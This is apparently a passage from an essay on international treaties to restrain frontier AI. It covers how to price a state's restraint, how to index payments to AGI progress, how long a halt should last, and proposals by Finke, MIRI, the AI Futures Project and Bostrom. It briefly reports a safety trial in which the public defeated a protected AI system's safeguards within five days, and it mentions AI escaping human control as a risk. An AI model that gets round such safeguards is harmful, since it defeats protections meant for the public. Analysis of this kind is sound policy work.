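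The result can also depend on the harness, the software that feeds a test to the model and tracks its work. When METR ran the same tasks on two harnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 122 minutes on the first and 164 on the second, though the gap may be due to chance. If the contract's trigger had been 150 minutes, the payer would have insisted on the first figure and the state on the second. A contract can name the harness, but that harness may be obsolete within a year.

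Installed computing power is harder to fake, because inspectors can count chips and power stations are easy to see. But the chip count measures effort more than results. If developers learned to train the same model with a third of the computing power, AGI could come much closer while the chip count stayed flat, and the state would get no top-up. The payer could also owe a top-up for data centres that only serve ordinary customers.

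AI revenue at least appears in audited accounts, but it depends on prices as well as the AI's ability. A model that anyone can download might transform the world without earning its maker much.

A forecasting panel's median is already a date, so it needs no conversion, and the panel can keep answering after any test has stopped being useful. But forecasters' medians differ so widely that the choice of panel could determine the result. On a website where anyone can enter a forecast, a state with 24 at stake could recruit people to enter early dates. Negotiators might let each side appoint half of a fixed panel and pay according to how far its median moves after signing. This would cancel some of the panel's initial bias, but not all of it, because the payment for a given move would still depend on the starting median. A ten-year move from 24 years away to 14 would earn the near-frontier state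 18, compared with 24 for a move from 15 to 5.

### A contract that named AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft have already written AGI into a commercial contract. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) traced the clause through the companies' statements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI intended to license some "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which gives a court little guidance. According to The Information, a 2023 agreement said AGI would arrive when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its early investors, about $100 billion.

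In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Six months later the companies changed the terms again. According to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. Quartz (2026) similarly reads it to mean that Microsoft no longer needs to judge whether OpenAI has reached AGI before working out what each side owes.

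In under seven years, the two companies moved from an undefined milestone to a profit figure, then to a panel, and finally to a fixed date and a cap. AGI had become the hardest term to keep, even though they had lawyers, courts and a shared interest in the business. Two rival governments would start with fewer of these advantages.

### When restraint slows its own index

The state's price for restraint depends on when AGI would arrive if the state were free to compete, but an index can only record progress made while the state holds back. This difference is negligible for a small latecomer but could be large for one of the two leading powers.

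Suppose that breakthroughs after signing would have brought AGI within 5 years in an open race, but the agreement halves the pace of progress. The index then implies that AGI is 10 years away, and the payer owes 11. If the state left and the race resumed, its option would be worth 83, so it should have received 24. The state is underpaid by 13 because its restraint slowed the progress that the index measures. A panel could estimate when AGI would have arrived without the agreement, but nobody could check the estimate.

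Top-ups also change each side's incentives. A payer that owes more whenever the frontier advances has a small extra reason to slow its own developers, which serves the agreement's purpose, but also one to hide their progress. The restrained state earns more when others speed up, so it has a reason to help them. It could publish research that the agreement still allows, or license ideas it can no longer use itself to a foreign laboratory, and collect the top-up as well.

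### When talking again beats a formula

The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed the theory of incomplete contracts to explain agreements with such gaps. Both parties may see that something important has changed but be unable to prove it to an outsider. Two governments might agree privately that AGI was much closer without any change in the index that a third party could act on. They would then have to renegotiate, and the result would depend on what each could do without the other.

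Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole replied that parties can in principle design a scheme that gets each side to report truthfully what both have seen. Hart and Moore answered that such schemes rely on penalties that both sides would later agree to waive. The penalties would be even less believable between governments.

The table compares the formula with renegotiation when the accepted date moves from 15 years to 5 soon after signing. The 59 is still in escrow, and the two sides equally split any gain from staying in the agreement.

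| State's catch-up time when the talks begin | Value of restraint to the payer when AGI arrives | Extra payment under the formula | Extra payment after renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100 | 24 | about 24 |
| 1 year | 150 | 24 | 45 |
| 5 years | 100 | 24 | 0 |

In the first row the two methods agree, so nobody needs an index. In the second, the payer would give up to 126 to keep the promise, and the state can demand a share of that by threatening to leave. Economists call this hold-up, and a payer that is very afraid of a race should want a formula as protection. In the last row, the state's engineers have gradually left during the agreement. Its programme is worth only 53, less than the 59 it would forfeit, so it can't credibly threaten to leave and gets nothing more. A state that expects to grow weaker under restraint should therefore insist on a formula before it signs.

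Renegotiation is better than an indexed payment when the index is poor, both governments can see how AI is changing, and the state being paid can still make its case heard. Ukraine's talks took months, and a payer might not have that long if the other state could secretly reach the frontier in that time. Renegotiation is also harder with many sellers, since each can hold out unless they have all accepted a rule like the 75% vote that bound the last of Ukraine's creditors.

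The two methods can work together if the index only determines when the talks start. When it crosses a trigger, the state immediately receives half the top-up, or 12, and the two sides have ninety days to agree on the rest. If they fail, an arbitrator picks one side's final offer in full, which discourages both from naming an extreme figure. The index would only need to show that AI had changed a great deal. The payer could also deposit the maximum top-up of 27 at signing, along with the base payment, so that the arbitrator could release the money without the payer's consent.

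## How long should restraint last when the arrival date is unknown?

Besides tying a state's payment to AI progress, the parties can agree to let the restriction end. A state gives up less by forgoing frontier AI for ten years than by forgoing it permanently, but neither side knows whether AGI would have arrived within those ten years.

### Giving up AGI or waiting for it

A state that renounces AGI permanently gives up the prize. Under a delay that binds everyone, it still expects the prize but has to wait. If AGI is five years away and an agreement holds every developer back for five years, the state loses the difference between the present value of the prize arriving in five years and its present value arriving in ten.

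| State | Discount rate | Cost of renouncing AGI for good | Cost of a five-year delay for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the frontier | 3.5% | 83 | 13 |
| Near the frontier | 10% | 60 | 23 |
| Latecomer | 3.5% | 33 | a gain of 12 |
| Latecomer | 10% | 24 | 1 |

If the near-frontier state discounts the future steeply, it loses less from permanent restraint because it puts less value on a prize five years away. But it also loses a larger share of that value with each extra year of delay.

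A payer can also learn how patient a near-frontier state is by offering it a choice. Suppose the payer offers 70 for permanent renunciation or 18 for joining a five-year delay. Neither a patient nor an impatient state would gain by misrepresenting its patience. The patient state takes the 18 because it would lose 83 by renouncing permanently, and the impatient state takes the 70 because it would lose 23 from the delay.

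The pattern reverses when AGI is distant. If it is thirty years away, a five-year delay costs the near-frontier state 6 at a discount rate of 3.5% and 2 at 10%, so a higher discount rate lowers the cost of both kinds of restraint. If AGI is T years away, the cost of a D-year delay rises with the discount rate until the rate reaches about ln(1 + D/T)/D, then falls. For a five-year delay, that turning point is 14% when AGI is five years away and 3% when it is thirty years away.

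The latecomer can benefit from a general delay. If it is allowed to keep working below the agreed ceiling, its chance of reaching the frontier in time rises from 39% to 63%. At the lower discount rate, this gain outweighs the loss from waiting.

All of this assumes that everyone waits. If the near-frontier state stops alone for five years and AGI arrives on schedule, it misses the prize and loses the full 83. If AGI is ten years away, that state loses almost nothing by stopping alone for five years, because it can catch up afterwards, but the latecomer would lose 17 of its 44.5. A state loses little from a temporary promise only if it expects to be back in the race well before AGI arrives.

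### Whether a fixed term covers the date

If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any year, a five-year restraint term has a 23% chance of covering the arrival date, a ten-year term about 40%, and a 25-year term 72%. Reaching 90% takes 45 years. If the yearly chance is 20%, a ten-year term has an 89% chance of covering the date.

How much it matters that restraint lasts until AGI arrives depends on whether it binds one developer or all of them. A payer that wants one fewer developer in the race when AGI arrives wastes its money if the restraint ends a year before that. A general halt does not have this problem, because five years without progress delay AGI by roughly five years, whenever it was due.

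If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, a near-frontier state with a 3.5% discount rate would ask 31 for a ten-year promise and 54 for a permanent one. A less patient state, with a 10% discount rate, would ask 23 and 29. Making the promise permanent adds 23 to the patient state's price but only about 6 to the impatient state's. However, the impatient state would be more likely to leave later.

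If the yearly chance of AGI is known to be 5%, the payer learns nothing from ten years without it, and the state will ask 31 again for the next ten. If nobody knows the yearly chance, both sides can learn a good deal by waiting. Suppose they think 20% and 2% are equally likely. If other developers race for ten years and nobody reaches AGI, the probability that the true figure is 2% rises from 50% to 88%, and the price of a new promise falls. Both sides would learn much less from a general halt, since the halt itself would explain why AGI had not arrived.

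The political scientist Barbara Koremenos based a theory of treaty duration on this kind of learning in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). In her model, states know that cooperation will benefit them but are unsure how the gains will be divided. They sign for a limited time, see how the agreement works, and renegotiate. The more uncertain the division, the more they want a limited term. Limited terms appeal to them less when results vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, because they then learn little from experience and have less reason to go through another negotiation.

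Nobody knows how the gains from AGI would be divided, which favours a short agreement on AI restraint. But forecasts of AGI's arrival also jump for reasons unrelated to any agreement, which weakens the case for a short one. Renewal reopens the bargaining too, and Fearon's work suggests that patient governments may hold out for a long time when lasting terms are at stake.

### What past treaties did about time

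Koremenos's main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last indefinitely, while some states without the bomb, including Italy and West Germany, resisted a permanent commitment whose effects they could not yet judge. They compromised on an initial term of 25 years, after which a conference would decide whether to extend the treaty. In May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely without a vote, alongside promises on disarmament and stronger reviews.

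The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used sunset clauses, which end a restriction on a set date unless the parties renew it. Iran agreed to limit its number of working centrifuges for ten years and the purity and quantity of its enriched uranium for fifteen. It could keep testing more advanced centrifuges on a small scale. Critics in Washington objected that Iran could comply throughout and then expand legally with better machines. The United States left in 2018, before any of these limits had expired.

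In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveys the termination terms of arms control and environmental treaties. The table lists several of them alongside the Iran deal.

| Agreement | Planned duration | Notice needed to withdraw | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | About 14 years, then until a party gave notice | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934 and the treaty ended in 1936 |
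| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then a decision on extension | Three months | Indefinite since 1995; only North Korea has announced withdrawal |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, with an extension of up to five | Three months | Extended in 2021, suspended by Russia in 2023, expired in 2026 |
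| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Main limits for 10 to 15 years | None set | The United States left in 2018 |

(Finke gives the notice period in the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but Article X of the treaty says three.)

The planned duration of these agreements did not reliably predict how long they lasted. The treaty on missile defences had no end date and lasted thirty years, until the United States decided it needed such defences. New START had a fixed end date, but Russia stopped taking part three years before then. These are only a few cases, and they involved weapons that already existed, so they are weak evidence of how long states would hold back from a technology that kept getting closer.

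None of the treaties Finke surveys ends when the parties meet an agreed safety standard. Their exit clauses mostly cover states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. Negotiators who wanted to end AI restraint once AI was safe enough would find no precedent in these treaties.

### Ending on a date or on a condition

Finke considers a cap on the computing power that developers may use to train a model. He assumes that NATO's members and China sign, that a few countries with weaker programmes stay outside, and that nobody can switch off a cheater's chips from abroad. He judges each possible condition for raising the cap by four criteria. Accuracy is how well the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies with money at stake try to satisfy it without reducing that danger. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that it has been met. The other two are how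 much freedom it leaves each state and whether earlier treaties have successfully used something like it.

| Way of ending or relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
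| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be agreed later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. That ranking favours progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope. But nobody has yet written a test for it that would stay reliable when companies try to pass it. In one safety trial that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

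Finke therefore recommends applying the cap from the first day and setting the conditions for relaxing it later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions, which would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke takes the two-stage structure from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to study the problem and added binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. He puts the limits first because AI moves faster than ozone depletion.

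Under this plan, any party can end the restriction by rejecting every proposed condition and then refusing the extension. A cautious finance minister should therefore probably treat the plan as a five-year delay with some chance of renewal.

Finke's own warning about fixed terms is that developers who expect no renewal will spend the last years preparing for the end. Under a five-year agreement, a company could finish its data centres in year four and have its best untried designs ready for the first day of year six, so the dangers the agreement had held back would all arrive at once. The parties might then have to tighten the limits as expiry approached, and tighter limits would be harder to enforce. Everyone with a stake in the renewal decision could also time their lobbying to the expiry date.

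Any signatory could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that buys enough chips to match the signatories and starts to build. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, so a signatory that gave notice when construction began could leave the agreement before the newcomer caught up. He notes that 72% of the agreements in Koremenos and Allison Nau's sample of 86 have longer notice periods.

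Four months' notice would give the leading powers little time to respond to a withdrawal. In Gan's model of a pause, the time in which a leader must respond to a breakout falls below six months within two years. If one power gave notice openly, the other could give notice the next day and be free only a day after the first. The larger danger is a state that prepares in secret and gives notice only when it is ready.

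Ending a halt on a condition instead of a date also changes the price of restraint, because nobody knows when the parties will meet the condition. Suppose a near-frontier state expects AGI in five years and joins a general halt. If the condition for ending the halt has a 5% chance of being met each year, the average wait is twenty years. At a 3.5% discount rate, the state would lose 34, compared with 42 under a fixed twenty-year halt. The loss is smaller because the halt might end early, and discounting gives the early years the most weight. If the state sees a one in four chance that the condition will never be met, its loss rises to 47. A state that suspected its rival of planning to veto every safety certificate would demand a high price or a fixed end date.

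### A halt until superintelligence is safe

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plan for a halt that would last until developers could build superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues say this could take decades. They think that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable and that developers are not on track to control such systems.

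The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run using more than 10²⁴ operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times that many operations to train its R1 model. People could keep using existing AI systems. Intelligence agencies and police would locate the chips, and monitors would check that their owners were running old models instead of training new ones.

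The coalition would also ban research that makes the rules harder to check or brings superintelligence closer, including work on better algorithms that would weaken the cap. Inspectors would enforce the ban through interviews and whistleblower protection. This ban is probably the hardest part to verify, because research leaves much less trace than a data centre.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without the rest of the world, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore want nearly every state to join. They would offer security and access to AI infrastructure, and where that failed, they would use sanctions or disrupt dangerous projects. A country that is behind in AI may matter little today to those paying for restraint, but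 several years into such a halt it could become important as one of the few states still able to end it.

Finke lists three of the plan's conditions for ending the halt: a scientific consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious global project under international monitoring. He rates the global project low on sovereignty because it could become powerful relative to any single member. If the agreement required a particular state to join the project, that state could keep the restrictions in force by staying out.

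Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI, cede the American lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, but they consider racing worse. Critics who think superintelligence is much easier to control, or much further away, would not accept these downsides.

### Ten slower years

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a shorter delay. In its scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's writers, who wants the transition to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

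The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments sign in 2029. They track down an estimated 98.5% of the world's chips, move them to licensed data centres that the other side may inspect, and control where new chips go. Companies then train better models under a shared ceiling that rises at the same rate for everyone. In 2035 they stop at about the level of the best human experts, and for five years they use those systems to work out how to control stronger ones. Development restarts in 2040, when the governments are confident it is safe.

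Alexander gives several reasons against a much longer delay. The deal might collapse, as New START and the Iran agreement did. A secret project using the hidden 1.5% of chips might reach superintelligence in somewhat more than a decade. Training will also get cheaper until a few scattered machines are enough, and the risk from other dangers, such as nuclear war, will add up in the meantime. The group's alternative, Plan S, is a full halt. Its members take it seriously, but *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes them as expecting that even a well-run Plan S "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another race.

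The pricing formula suggests that the United States would resist a long pause more than China would. Suppose that superintelligence is the prize, and that an agreement signed one year before it would arrive postpones it by ten years. If the United States were sure of being in time, it would lose 29 at a discount rate of 3.5% and 57 at 10%. With the two-year catch-up time assumed earlier for China, the prize's value to China would rise from 38 to 68 at 3.5%, because China would have time to draw level. At 10% it would fall by 2. Alexander similarly argues that an enforced tie suits China because it is losing the race.

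The delay could still be worthwhile for the leader if it made the outcome safer. Suppose a catastrophe means only that nobody gets the prize. At a 3.5% discount rate, a ten-year wait is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good outcome from 60% to at least 85%. At 10%, a state that already puts that chance above 37% could not justify a ten-year wait on this basis, even if the wait removed all the danger. Counting the harm of the catastrophe itself would make waiting more attractive at both rates.

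The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would see things this way. China leads in electricity, batteries, robots and many other industries, and its leaders may not believe a lag of about eight months in AI will hurt them much. In the formula, if China were sure of being in time, it would lose as much from the delay as the United States. Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's writers, conceded in reply that this would weaken the case for China to join, but said it would strengthen the American case.

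The same critic objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, when the two governments disagree about a risky training method, their presidents bargain and threaten until one gives way. If neither does, each government can destroy the other's data centres, which both have deliberately built where the rival could easily reach them. The critic thinks neither government would expose so much of its economy without knowing how disputes would be settled before it came to that. Kokotajlo replied that the plan is better than no deal, and invited better proposals. The plan may lead to a better outcome, but his reply doesn't address whether either government would sign it.

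In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson objects that Plan A holds back software but lets companies build enormous amounts of computing power while the governments wait. If control failed, that hardware could make a runaway improvement in AI far faster than it would be today. He adds that companies must publish their research, including methods the governments have banned, so a state that broke the agreement could use all of them at once. During the 2030s, more companies and countries would also acquire enough computing power to try. The group's answer is the mutual threat to destroy data centres, and the plan depends heavily on both governments believing it.

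Other readers want a slower plan or doubt that this one is slow enough to work. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one proposes restricting chip supply while allowing some software progress, which might gain 15 to 30 years. Another wants to ban AI researchers from sharing their discoveries, because a sufficiently efficient algorithm could make limits on data centres useless. Kokotajlo replied that such a ban would make it harder for the public to judge the dangers, though he was open to it if it gained political support. A commenter on Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* thinks that running millions of expert-level systems for years would produce superintelligence long before 2040.

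Kokotajlo has since changed his view of how to begin. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, he says the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that slowing American developers slows China's too, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress. If he is right, the first years of a delay might require no payment to China, though the United States would lose part of its lead.

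### A short pause at the end

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the lives lost by waiting. He counts only the interests of people already alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He assumes that a well-controlled superintelligence would cure ageing and raise the average remaining life from 40 years to about 1,400. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen people's lives on average as long as the chance of extinction was below 97%.

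Waiting becomes attractive if it makes the launch safer. Let p be the chance of catastrophe today, s the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ the present yearly death rate (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The best wait in years is

(1/s) × ln( p(m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁) ),

or zero if this is negative. The table shows the result for several cases.

| Chance of catastrophe today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
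|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

Long waits are best only when the danger is high and falls slowly. If it falls quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it barely falls, waiting usually leads to more deaths than it prevents. Launching when the formula says is best carries risks that many governments would not accept. If the danger starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the formula's best launch date is when the chance of killing everyone is still 19%.

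Discounting can lengthen or shorten the best wait. In the case just described, discounting at 3% lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3, because most of the extra life lies centuries away and is worth little today. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the same discount rate shortens the wait from 9.2 years to 6.7, because an impatient person wants the better life soon. The pricing formula behaves like this second case when AGI is close, because it assumes a state enjoys the prize on arrival.

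Bostrom then considers the wait before and after AGI exists separately. Before it exists, safety researchers can only study weaker systems. Once they have AGI, they can test it, restrict it and use it to help with their work, so he expects rapid progress for weeks or months, slowing over the following years. In most of his cases, the best policy is to pause at that point for between a few months and a few years. Sometimes it is best to speed up beforehand to reach that stage sooner, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

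Plan A also includes a full stop late, when AI matches the best human experts, but it slows development for years beforehand and then waits five more years. The disagreement is partly about how quickly safety work would progress once researchers had such systems, and partly about whose interests count. Bostrom leaves future generations out of this analysis, but notes his earlier argument that very long delays can be worthwhile for their sake if the delays reduce extinction risk. Even among people alive today, he expects the old, the sick and the poor to want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

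He also worries about how governments would carry out a pause. It might come too early and discredit later ones, push work into secret military programmes, or let chips and algorithms accumulate until the restart was more dangerous than steady progress would have been. He would most like the leading developer to use part of its lead to work on safety, since that pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. He thinks that if the United States and China were level, they might agree to suspend large training runs for a finite period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

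A pause could also last too long. Bostrom compares a government with a swimmer who wants to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. A single international body with wide discretion over the date might keep extending the pause for decades. Under Finke's five-year term, the restriction would lapse unless the parties agreed to continue it, so such a body could not extend it alone. But the same rule would let one impatient government end the restraint while the systems were still unsafe.
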